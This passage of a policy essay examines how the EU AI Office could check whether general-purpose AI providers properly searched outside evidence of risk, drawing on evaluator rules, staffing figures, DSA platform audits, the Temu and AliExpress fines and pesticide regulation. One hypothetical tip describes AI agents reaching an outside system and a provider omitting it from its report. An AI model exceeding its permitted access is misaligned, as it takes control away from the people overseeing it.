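None of these clearly covers an independent researcher who thinks that a provider overlooked an incident. The researcher doesn't work with the provider or build on its model, and the complaint tool is for systems, while the researcher's complaint is about a model. 高 describes the tool more broadly, as open to anyone for suspected breaches that only the Office handles. The researchers who found the wiki and RubyGems cases published their findings, and the Office should read such work. But a researcher with sensitive evidence needs a private way to report it, and the Office could provide one by stating that the complaint tool accepts reports about models.

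The Scientific Panel can also prepare a "qualified alert" about a model on its own initiative, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Issuing the alert takes a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes on a full panel of 60. The Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand measures. If it decides against all three, it closes the alert.

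Thirty-one votes are hard to gather over a suspicion that one company left out an incident, but the panel has two options that need fewer. If a third of the members agree (20 on a full panel), its rapporteur for a task can ask the Office to demand documents from a provider, though the Office can refuse. Three members can request a hearing with outside parties, where the victims of an incident or the researchers who discovered it could give evidence. The panel has to publish a hearing's participants and conclusions, so hearings suit incidents that are already public. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and how well people can monitor new models.

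A tip is seldom enough for a finding, but the Office can use it to decide what to ask. If an employee reports that agents reached an outside system on 12 May and that the Model Report omitted it, the Office can request a list of all such events between April and June, with the records that the provider must keep for five years. Asking only about 12 May would get a quicker answer, but it might reveal to the provider which employee reported the event.

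## Who is qualified to judge the evidence?

Following up a tip, re-running a search or comparing two lists of incidents requires someone who knows the subject and is preferably independent of the company. The Code has rules on who is competent to test a model, but none on who is competent to search the literature or run an expert panel. The AI Office's unit for the most advanced models has about 40 people, and in some fields the Office will struggle to find outside experts without ties to the industry.

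### What providers' testers need, and searchers do not

Under Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories use evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The appendix lists three indicative qualifications:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having developed a published evaluation method for that risk which is peer-reviewed or widely used
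- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or working in a neighbouring one

The teams must also have enough time, staff, computing power and information. The Code's example of adequate time is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators. They need significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, proper information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets if they will see any. A signatory can do without them if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the signatory looked early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

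Nothing similar covers Measure 3.1. A company could give an intern two days to review the literature on pandemic viruses, and the Office could object only that the search was not "appropriate" for the risk or that the company had put too few resources into the work.

Appendix 3 probably does not cover searches for outside evidence, because it specifies the evaluations that Measure 3.2 requires, and outside evidence has its own measure. A reviewer might argue that it does, because the glossary defines a model evaluation as "a systemic risk assessment technique that can be used in all stages" of risk assessment, and a literature review fits that wording.

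The qualifications would be a poor fit anyway. A virologist with a doctorate may never have learned to build a database search, which Hamilton and colleagues found is difficult even for experienced specialists. A better rule would require one person who knows the field and another who knows how to search its literature.

### Who inside the company answers for the search

Commitment 8 partly fills the gap. It does not require searchers to be experts, but it does require somebody to be responsible for their work. Signatories assign four responsibilities:

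- Oversight means supervising the whole process of assessing and mitigating risk.
- Ownership means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring means helping and checking the people who do that.
- Assurance means telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the process is adequate.

The Code also describes a structure that satisfies this measure, as far as it suits the risks. A board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the management of those risks and must not run the businesses that create them. A head of internal audit or similar officer provides assurance, supported by an audit team and by outsiders "as appropriate". Smaller companies can use simpler versions.

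In that structure, support and monitoring includes "conducting risk assessments", so the search for outside evidence would normally belong to an executive who does not run the product. This protects against a search that stops when the release date arrives. Companies may organise themselves differently, but would then have to show that their arrangement was clear.

Internal auditors could check a search better than the AI Office can. An auditor can interview the researcher who did the reading and look through the team's shared folder, including the message in which somebody dismissed a study. The Office cannot directly compel any of this. The auditor could also pay a university librarian to do a second search without seeing the first. But auditors tend to know more about procedures than about the subject being searched, so they might never notice that a search had missed the most important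 paper, even though they would easily notice that nobody had recorded the search dates.

Bringing in an outside firm solves some of this but creates another problem, because the provider pays the firm. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites research showing that such incentives bias financial audits towards what management wants. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company's accounts. The comparison is fair for firms that get much of their income from one client, but much weaker for a university that takes one small contract. The AI Office should therefore ask what else the firm sells to the provider.

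Under Measure 8.2, boards oversee the resources given to the people with these responsibilities. The resources include staff, money and "access to information and knowledge", which would reasonably include journal subscriptions and translation. Under Measure 8.3, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that assessment staff have incentives to reach an unbiased view and enough independence to do so.

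The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should do first. It focuses on the four responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It combines legal analysis with best practice from other safety-critical industries to produce a checklist. The legal analysis draws partly on *effet utile*, the principle that EU law should be read so that it has practical effect.

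That principle helps with outside evidence. Suppose a company names an executive for testing, one for security and one for incident reports, but nobody for literature reviews or expert consultation. On a narrow reading, it has allocated all four responsibilities, but on a reading that gives the commitment practical effect, it has made nobody responsible for one part of its risk analysis. Signatories describe the allocation in the Framework, which the Office already receives, so an official can check for such gaps without a formal request.

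### How many people the AI Office has

Published staff numbers for the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models differ too little to matter. Shortly before the enforcement powers began, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported that the unit had 36 people. Commissioner Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The New York Times put the unit at about 40 people in late September, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

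A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units have 71 people combined and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts across them during 2027.

Outsiders think the Office needs far more staff. According to Christoph, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall, according to their 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. If the Commission fills all the new posts, the two units will together have about 111 people, some of whom work on rules for other kinds of AI. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups told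 the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

#### What checking would cost

A full check of outside evidence would take roughly a quarter of the unit's staff time. About 33 models were over the legal threshold in July 2025, and each has at least four compulsory risks to assess, which makes 132 assessments. Suppose each model has one report a year, and checking the evidence on one risk takes 15 working days, including a separate search, a comparison of incidents and some calls to experts. The total is 1,980 days, or nine of the unit's 36 people working 220 days each. The unit also has to read test results, security measures and incident reports.

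The number could easily be too high or too low. A provider can reduce the work by covering several models in one report and reusing a search. But signatories normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, and they may list more than four risks. The chairs also cited estimates of hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. At 200 models, the same calculation gives about 55 people, more than the whole unit has. The Office has also taken on supervising AI systems that companies build on their own models.

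The Office therefore can't fully check every assessment, but it could check a sample. Checking one in ten would take about one person's working year at the current number of assessments. Providers wouldn't know which claim the Office would pick, so even a small sample would give them a reason to search properly.

#### What the staff know

Staff knowledge may be a tighter limit than staff time. Virkkunen said that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They are well placed to judge evidence about hacking, but perhaps less well placed to judge evidence about growing viruses, swaying voters or harming teenagers' mental health. The Office does have active researchers. According to the European Commission, nine of its staff wrote a 2026 paper in *Science* on proportionality in AI risk evaluations, together with two staff from the Joint Research Centre,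 the Commission's science service.

The chairs found the staff exceptional but so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They proposed a separate foresight unit to do this. The gap matters for outside evidence because a reviewer who starts reading about a field only when a provider's report arrives will find it hard to say what the report left out.

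The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The European Commission says he supports its scientific work on general-purpose models, including testing and evaluation. One adviser can improve the questions the Office asks, but can't keep up with the literature on every risk.

The AI Office struggled to hire in 2025. The chairs admired the UK's AI Security Institute, which paid technical staff well above normal government rates, hired quickly and approached candidates directly. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two people had moved from the Office to the institute that year. The institute's initial funding of £100 million was more than double the Office's budget of €46.5 million.

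### The Scientific Panel and other outside help

The Office's main source of outside expertise is the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that held its first meeting in the summer of 2026. The panel's tasks include giving opinions on the systemic risks of general-purpose models and on methods for assessing them, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*.

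The European Commission (2025) required candidates to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, both when they applied and throughout their term. The panel's 60 members should include one to three nationals of each member state and of each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). This quota applies only if suitable candidates exist and the panel can still cover the relevant areas of expertise, so it should not force the Commission to leave out a needed specialist.

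The European Commission's rules setting up the panel call for "multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary" experts with up-to-date knowledge of different aspects of AI. This favours people who study AI from several angles, and may exclude an excellent virologist or criminologist who has never worked on it. Yet the Office needs such specialists for some questions, such as how often amateurs fail to grow a virus.

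Two other groups are less suitable for judging a provider's evidence because both include industry. The Advisory Forum has 174 members from academia, civil society and business. According to the European Commission, the Network of Evaluators brings together research institutions, companies and public bodies to refine methods for testing models. Both could help the Office find qualified people, and civil society members of the Forum may know of harms that journals never report.

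The Office also pays for outside expertise, such as the consortium with SecureBio and GovAI that works on biological and other weapons. The Joint Research Centre publishes studies by outside scientists. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), addresses which models belong in the most regulated class. The Office could commission and publish a review of the research on AI persuasion in the same way. It would then have a standard for judging Model Reports before any arrived, and signatories would have to take the review into account when identifying risks.

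### How the Commission appoints independent experts

Articles 3 and 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted by the European Commission in July, govern the experts who carry out Commission evaluations of models. The Commission has three ways to appoint them:

1. It can publish a call for expressions of interest. It may build a standing list from the replies and later pick people from the list without another selection.
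2. It can directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel.
3. It can hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission considers whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a provider. It also considers contracts with the provider under evaluation "or any other provider" over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Contracts with other providers matter because an expert paid by a rival could gain from a harsh verdict. Every appointed expert must make a declaration of interest, stay independent for the whole appointment, and keep the provider's information secure.

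The Commission weighs these factors, so a contract with the provider six months ago does not automatically rule an expert out, and an expert without one is not necessarily independent. A consultant whose last contract ended 13 months before the evaluation could fall outside the minimum period the Commission must review, although it may look back further. The listed factors don't clearly cover hopes of a future job with the provider, and the regulation sets no waiting period before an expert can go to work there.

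The list also includes previous appointments by the Commission, but it is unclear whether these count against an expert, because they suggest dependence on repeat work, or in the expert's favour, because they suggest the Commission has already vetted them. If they count against experts, the Office will quickly run out of specialists in small fields.

A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria. This stops companies from vetoing their critics. None of the listed factors concerns hostility to industry, so an expert who campaigns against a company could be formally independent. But the company would attack that expert's judgement in its reply, so the Office would do better to ask them to suggest missing sources and let somebody else decide how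 much those sources matter.

The two articles cover only evaluations of models. They do not cover experts who help the Office read a provider's answer to a request for information, even though such experts would do most of the checking of literature searches and panels. The Office could apply the same tests of independence to them.

### Where independent experts are scarce

Christoph calls the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models "thinner still" than the Office's own staff. The people who know these models best have usually worked for or with the companies that make them. The chairs praised the UK institute for hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the experience that made those recruits valuable would count against them in a test of independence.

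A stricter independence test would shrink the pool further. In an invented example, 40 people in Europe can judge evidence on AI agents escaping human control. Excluding the 20 who had a contract with a provider in the past year leaves 20 candidates, and excluding the 30 who had one in the past three years leaves ten. If half of the ten decline, the Office has five people to cover every provider.

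The shortage should be milder for outside evidence than for model evaluations, because much of the evidence isn't about AI. Criminologists can judge research on fraud, political scientists can judge research on campaigns, and most of them have probably never had a contract with an AI company. Independent experts are harder to find in biology, since providers pay biosecurity specialists to test their models and governments restrict what others may say. They are probably hardest to find for loss of control, because much of the relevant literature comes from AI companies or from organisations that depend on them for access.

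The Office can also make do with fewer experts by dividing the work. A person who does a separate literature search needs only the question and a cut-off date. They never see the provider's files, so they can't leak them and need no special security arrangements. An official can then compare the studies they found with those the provider listed. Only the last step, judging whether a missing study would have changed the risk estimate, needs an expert who is both independent and cleared to read the Model Report.

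### What the Office has learned about outside evaluators

At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the Office proposed scoring the qualifications and independence of the evaluators whom providers hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports that experts from 19 organisations took part and generally welcomed the idea. They also raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and its criteria for financial and management independence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

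According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the Office chose participants for their experience in testing models or their record in AI governance. Some of them would presumably be scored under the system they were discussing. This is hard to avoid in a small field, but it is a reason for the Office to choose the final criteria itself. The call also excluded the Scientific Panel and the Commission's own experts from the discussion, so the scoring system does not determine who is qualified to work for the regulator.

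Much of it could still carry over to people who review outside evidence, whether a provider or the Office hires them.

| What model evaluators need | What reviewers of outside evidence would need |
|---|---|
| Significant expertise in the risk | The same, for the particular question. A specialist in political persuasion is not qualified to judge virology. |
| Skill and experience in testing models | Skill in searching for studies and judging their quality, such as a record of work on systematic reviews |
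| Information security | The same, but only for reviewers who see the provider's files |
| Freedom from the provider's financial, operational and management influence | The same, with a declaration of the reviewer's own publications on the question |
| Adequate time, for example 20 business days | Adequate time for each risk, probably somewhat less than for designing and running new tests |

The requirements for model evaluators include nothing closely comparable to the declaration of publications. A reviewer who finds that a provider overlooked an important study may have written that study. This will happen often in a small field, and the reviewer may be right. A second reader should decide how much the study matters.

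The Office is now considering closer outside scrutiny by "embedded" evaluators, who have employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. It announced a January 2027 workshop on them in the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November. The topics include whether a regulator should grade these evaluators, how to credit work they can't discuss publicly, and whether they need cooling-off periods and rotation.

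Credit for confidential work would matter for reviewers of evidence on nuclear weapons, because some of their best qualifications may be secret. Rotating evaluators is harder to recommend. It reduces the chance that they become too friendly with the company, but it also removes people who have learned where the records are, and in a small field there may be nobody to replace them.

Embedded evaluators could also watch a provider gather outside evidence. For example, they could ask a researcher why she stopped after two databases, or sit in on an expert panel. If the Office wants them to do this, it should say so in their terms, because evaluators chosen for their skill at testing models will probably spend their time on that.

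## Does closer checking produce better evidence or only better paperwork?

A researcher who knows an evaluator is watching may read more papers or only keep neater notes. For decades, regulators in other fields have required companies to assess their own risks, and they have seen both responses. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission also judges companies' assessments of their own risks. In 2026 it fined two companies for poor assessments.

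### Why a duty to follow a process invites box-ticking

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) compares three ways of regulating a hazard. A regulator can tell companies which equipment to use, limit the harm they cause, or require them to study their own hazards and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring companies to plan suits industries where companies differ too much for a single rule and the regulator can't easily measure the harm. Food safety is a standard example, because inspectors can't test every meal. AI fits this description too, so it was reasonable for the Code to ask for a process.

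The weakness of a planning duty is that the company pays for the planning while much of the benefit goes to other people. When further searching no longer helps the company, it has a reason to produce the cheapest plan the regulator will accept. It doesn't have this reason if it would also suffer from the harm, or if the regulator can tell a cheap plan from a good one. An AI company would lose a great deal if somebody stole its model, so it probably searches carefully for evidence about theft. It would lose much less if its chatbot made voters slightly easier to mislead, so the Office has more reason to check its search for evidence of that risk.

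Planning duties can still work. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) compared factories in US states that required plans for reducing toxic chemicals with factories in other states. The requirement was associated with a fall of roughly 30% in reported releases, but the effect faded after about six years. Perhaps factories identified the easiest reductions in their early plans and repeated them in later ones. A provider might likewise learn a lot from its first review of research on AI-assisted fraud, but its fifth might only repeat the first.

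*Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman 1992) describes a different mechanism. US civil rights law forbade discrimination at work without saying what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These signalled that they took the law seriously, whether or not they changed whom they hired and promoted. Edelman and her colleagues later found that judges had begun accepting such structures as evidence of compliance, so employers had helped to define what the law required.

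The Code's word "appropriate" leaves similar room for interpretation. If the Office accepts a paragraph about "consulting domain experts" in the first Model Reports, such paragraphs will become the normal way to comply. Symbolic compliance is less likely when enforcers look at what a compliance structure achieved, and it also seems less likely when a specific person has to answer for the result. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, found that US workplaces that gave a person or committee responsibility for diversity made broader progress than those that relied on training. This supports the Code's rules on allocating responsibility, provided that companies make someone responsible for outside evidence.

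*The Audit Society* (Power, 1997) explains why checking can make things worse. Auditors can seldom judge the quality of the work, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling quality. The organisation then puts its effort into being easy to audit. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a search log has a date, a number of hits and a reason for each exclusion, but cannot tell from the log whether the person who excluded a paper understood it. The problem disappears when the auditor can examine the thing itself, for example by counting the stock in a warehouse or repeating the literature search.

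### What platforms' published risk assessments contain

The DSA creates the conditions for all three mechanisms. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Each year these services must assess the systemic risks they create, such as the spread of illegal products or harm to fundamental rights, and pay an outside auditor to examine their compliance. They publish versions of the risk assessment and the audit report. The Commission has not told them which method to use. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that, among eight social media platforms, only Facebook and Instagram, which have the same owner, reported risk in the same way.

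The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation, compared three rounds of risk assessments from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) found that the later reports were better structured and easier to read, but that their content had not meaningfully improved. Each ran to more than 100 pages. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining why, and X described three tiers of risk without giving the criteria for each.

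ECNL also looked at how the platforms used outside evidence. TikTok named a conference it had attended but not what it had learned there. Several platforms cited a stakeholder forum without responding to its published recommendations. None addressed research that Amnesty, the Panoptykon Foundation and others had published about them during the period, although a recital of the DSA calls for assessments based on "the best available information and scientific insights". A platform that disagreed with this research could have explained why in a paragraph.

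Some of the missing evidence was the platforms' own data. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation decisions and reversed its decision in 247,357 cases, or 51%, according to its transparency report. ECNL found no real discussion of these figures in YouTube's risk assessment. A company trying to understand its risks would want to explain that reversal rate. The rate doesn't mean that half of all decisions were mistakes, because users appeal mainly when they think a decision was wrong.

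ECNL campaigns for more disclosure and judged the reports against its own recommendations, so some of its criticisms reflect a higher standard than the law sets. It also saw only the public versions. Its finding that the reports improved in form but not in substance is harder to dismiss, because it applied the same standard each time. Others reached similar conclusions about the first round. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticised the lack of reporting on data, metrics and methods, and Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* called Meta's assessment rather formalistic, with far more about safeguards than about risks. The article added that it was no surprise Meta had relied on its existing practices and policies, given the lack of direction from the Commission.

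### What the auditors checked

The audits mostly checked procedure, as Power would have predicted. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 audit reports from the first round, 17 of them written by EY, KPMG and Deloitte. The auditors checked whether a platform had documented a risk-assessment process and linked its risks to safeguards, and their recommendations were generally vague requests for clearer policies. Platforms must, for instance, carry out an extra assessment before launching a feature that could critically affect their risks. In at least three audits, the auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, rather than saying whether a particular launch had needed one.

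Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY copied its criteria for auditing Facebook from the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions of unclear terms. EY's contract with Meta made Meta responsible for interpreting the law. EY was therefore partly judging Facebook against the company's own reading of the law, which is close to what Edelman described.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors examined three duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The results are worrying for honest companies. TikTok's auditor admitted that it lacked the evidence to assess some matters, and TikTok received negative conclusions on them. YouTube's auditor said it had validated the system for telling minors from adults and reached a positive conclusion, but gave no method or accuracy figures. There were only four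 reports, three of them by EY, so the difference may reflect the audit firms' habits. But if the Office treated admitted gaps as worse than unsupported confidence, providers would soon stop admitting gaps.

According to Albert, the only negative opinions on risk assessment and safeguards in the round came from FTI Consulting, which audited X. X had claimed that a separate assessment of its data-related risks existed but did not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's ongoing investigation, and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the following year. BDO followed industry guidance and gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. In the first round, auditors had used the same guidance to withhold opinions on the risk duties of four platforms, including AliExpress, which the Commission later fined for breaching those duties.

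### How the Temu case ended

The Commission can buy products from a shop and test them, so it did not have to rely on auditors in the case of Temu, a Chinese online marketplace. It opened proceedings in October 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commission's preliminary findings of July 2025 faulted Temu's risk assessment for "relying on general industry information rather than on specific details" about Temu's own marketplace.

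The Commission confirmed this on 28 May 2026 and fined Temu €200 million. Commissioner Virkkunen said risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives three reasons for the decision. Temu had used general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service, "including public reports and testing". It had also seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and had not properly assessed how its recommendations and its payments to influencers could spread them. An independent organisation had bought chargers and baby toys for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the chargers had failed basic safety tests. Customs and market surveillance data also showed high rates of non-compliance.

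Temu called the fine disproportionate. *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports its response that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. The objection is partly fair, because nobody had told platforms what a good first assessment looked like. It is a weaker defence of Temu's estimate, which was wrong and which Temu could have checked by testing some of its own chargers.

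In October the Commission accepted Temu's corrective plan, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu promised an analysis specific to its platform and "reliable metrics" of whether its safeguards work, and it has four months to produce an interim assessment. That assessment will therefore arrive about 28 months after the one the Commission condemned.

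It is too early to say whether the fine improved Temu's evidence. On 17 November the European Commission announced further preliminary findings, this time about safeguards (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). According to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026), Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks, and it often failed to follow up its own spot checks. If the findings stand, Temu collected some of the right evidence but did not act on it.

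In July 2026, the European Commission gave AliExpress, another marketplace, a larger fine of €550 million for failing both to assess and to reduce risks (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress relied on one quantitative indicator, which, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, did not adequately measure whether its moderation kept illegal products from appearing or reappearing. A regulator that checked only whether AliExpress used a metric would have missed this weakness. AliExpress too called the fine disproportionate, as Jahangir reported in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026).

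### What carries over to AI providers

The Commission's main complaint against Temu was that it relied on general information about online shopping and lacked facts about its own service. That complaint does not transfer directly to Measure 3.1 of the Code, which calls for information that isn't tied to one model. A provider that cites general research on fraud therefore meets the measure. If it stopped there, it would repeat Temu's mistake, because later measures require it to connect the research to its own model.

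The words "public reports" in the Temu decision may matter more to AI providers. Consumer groups had complained about Temu in May 2024, before the assessment that the Commission faulted. Such reports come from outside the company but concern its own product. For AI providers, the nearest equivalent would be psychiatrists' case reports about users of a particular chatbot. These fit awkwardly into the Code because they are not tests of the model and are too specific to count as model-independent information. A provider could leave them out of both files without technically breaching either measure, so the Office should ask about them specifically.

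The Commission's method of proof works only for common harms. There were plenty of chargers to buy, so the Commission could show that Temu's estimate was wrong. The Office could do something similar with experiments on persuasion or with police and bank data on fraud. It can't do so for an AI-assisted pandemic, where a provider's estimate can be ten times too low for decades without any event revealing it.

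The 28-month timetable is also discouraging, because an AI provider would have replaced the model in question several times by then. The DSA also lets the Commission impose periodic penalty payments, which the AI Act does not allow for these providers, and the published assessments let outsiders find weaknesses for the Commission. Tech Policy Press has put the reports into a library that AI assistants can search, with references to the original pages (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). No outsider could build such a library for Model Reports, because the Office keeps them confidential.

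Some AI providers fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Google and Meta already did, and Peers notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, so OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's risks to elections, public health and mental well-being under the DSA. The Office could compare that assessment with OpenAI's Model Reports. If one cites a study of heavy chatbot users and the other covers the same risk without citing it, the Office could ask OpenAI why.

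### When outsiders repeated a compulsory literature search

EU pesticide law has the closest thing to a compulsory version of Measure 3.1. A company applying for approval of an active substance must submit the peer-reviewed research from the past ten years on the substance's side effects. In its 2011 guidance, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) asks applicants to document their search and explain why they excluded papers, much like the model record described earlier.

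In 2014 the campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe searched the literature on several substances itself and compared the results with the official files. Its report, *Missed & Dismissed*, concluded that applicants had left out many relevant academic studies, and that regulators had made little use of the rest when they set safe exposure levels. Manufacturers usually reply that academic studies often don't follow official test guidelines, use small samples, or test a commercial mixture instead of the pure substance. These are fair reasons to give a study less weight but poor reasons to leave it out of the file, because the regulator then can't judge its weight for itself. The campaigners used their own view of what counted as relevant, so how many relevant studies were left out is open to dispute.

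In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides in the European Union* (2023), Axel Mie and Christina Rudén examined companies' own unpublished studies, not the published literature, and their comparison leaves less room for argument about relevance. They identified 35 studies of effects on the developing brain that companies had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency, then looked for each one in the EU's files. Nine (26%) were missing, and Mie and Rudén judged that seven of those had an actual or potential effect on regulation. Manufacturers answered that they had met the EU's requirements in force at the time. That may settle the legal question, but the EU's assessors still lacked the evidence.

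The pesticide rules were far more detailed than Measure 3.1, and applications still left out important studies. But the detail helped outsiders find the gaps, because they knew which studies each application contained. In 2019 the EU changed the rules to make such gaps easier to spot. Companies must now notify EFSA of the studies they commission, so that they can't quietly drop one with an unwelcome result. EFSA also publishes applications and asks the public whether other relevant studies exist.

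### The dispute over prescriptive rules

Supporters of detailed, comparable records argue that nobody can check a search that the provider didn't record. ECNL urges the Commission to define the data that platforms must disclose, and doubts that later rounds will improve otherwise. The strongest version of the argument applies even when companies are honest. Two careful providers may describe equally good searches so differently that the Office can't compare them, and both would benefit from knowing what the Office expects.

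The pesticide case supports half of this argument, because a standard record made omissions easier to find but did not prevent them. The DSA provides less evidence about the value of a standard format than it seems to, because platforms never had one. It shows that repetition alone improves the layout of reports. The drafters earlier proposed a performance indicator as a measurable standard, then dropped it. It would have counted types of evidence and ignored their quality, much as AliExpress's metric missed what mattered.

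Industry groups want rules about results. CCIA Europe, a trade association, said when the Code came out that it placed a disproportionate burden on providers. The strongest argument for the industry's position is that rules should aim at safe models and sound risk estimates, and a company that achieves both with an unrecorded phone call has done better than one that keeps a perfect log but doesn't. Supporters can also argue that biosecurity specialists are scarce, so each day they spend on forms is a day they don't spend on safety, and that detailed rules go out of date and lead companies to do only what the rules ask for.

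The Temu case partly supports the industry view, since failed chargers were more persuasive than any argument about method. But a rule about results works only where there are results to measure. Suppose a provider puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years is 99.9% under the provider's figure and 99.0% under the true one, so a decade without a catastrophe would give the Office almost no evidence of the error. Companies can also game results, as Volkswagen did when it programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Rules about results could replace much of the process for fraud or harm to users' mental health, where there are cases to count, but little of it for biological attack or loss of control.

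Whether the complaint about cost is justified depends on what companies have to write. In the earlier example, recording a reason for each of the 38 papers read in full would take about three hours, at five minutes a paper. If every note has to pass through the legal department, the work could take many times longer. The Office can limit the extra work by accepting rough working notes and not treating every admitted gap as a breach.

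A third view is that regulators should gather the evidence once for everyone. Evidence on how often amateurs fail to grow a virus is the same for every provider, so ten companies searching for it separately would waste effort, and each has a stake in the answer. A public review would remove the conflict of interest and help small companies most. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research that Yoshua Bengio chairs, already covers some of this evidence, and signatories would have to take account of it if the Office sent it to them.

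One shared search could save a lot of work. If ten providers each spend 20 working days, twice a year, on each of the four compulsory risks, that comes to 1,600 days a year. One public team spending 60 days on each risk twice a year would need 480. But separate searches can find studies that a single search misses. If three providers each find 70% of the relevant studies and their gaps are unrelated, together they find about 97%. A single review that finds 90% would do worse, and every provider relying on it would miss the same studies. In practice the gaps overlap more than this, so the benefit is smaller, and it exists only if somebody combines the lists.

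The Temu case points to another limit of shared reviews. They are general by design, so each provider would still have to work out what a review means for its own model. Staff who read a summary of the findings may also understand them less well than staff who had to look for them.

### Comparing the remedies

Five remedies come up repeatedly in these disputes, and a determined provider could get round each of them.

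| Remedy | Cost | How a provider could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template for search records | A few hours per search. Little for the Office, unless it reads them all. | Fill in every field truthfully for a narrow search, or have a language model fill them in |
| Random deep check of one claim | About 15 working days of the Office's time per claim, and little for the provider | Make fewer and vaguer claims, so that there is less to check |
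| Required explanation of contrary evidence | A page or two per risk | Rebut weak studies and ignore strong ones, or search less in order to find fewer |
| Tracing evidence to decisions | Low if staff note changes as they make them, high if they reconstruct them later | Make trivial changes to a test and credit them to the literature |
| Shared evidence base | Several full-time staff or a research contract, paid for by the public | Cite it without reading it, or lobby over what it includes |

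Fixed templates are the cheapest remedy and the most likely to produce only paperwork. Language models can now write a polished review in an hour, so a complete form is weak evidence of effort. Templates are still useful because they give reviewers the exact search terms, which lets them start a deep check much sooner.

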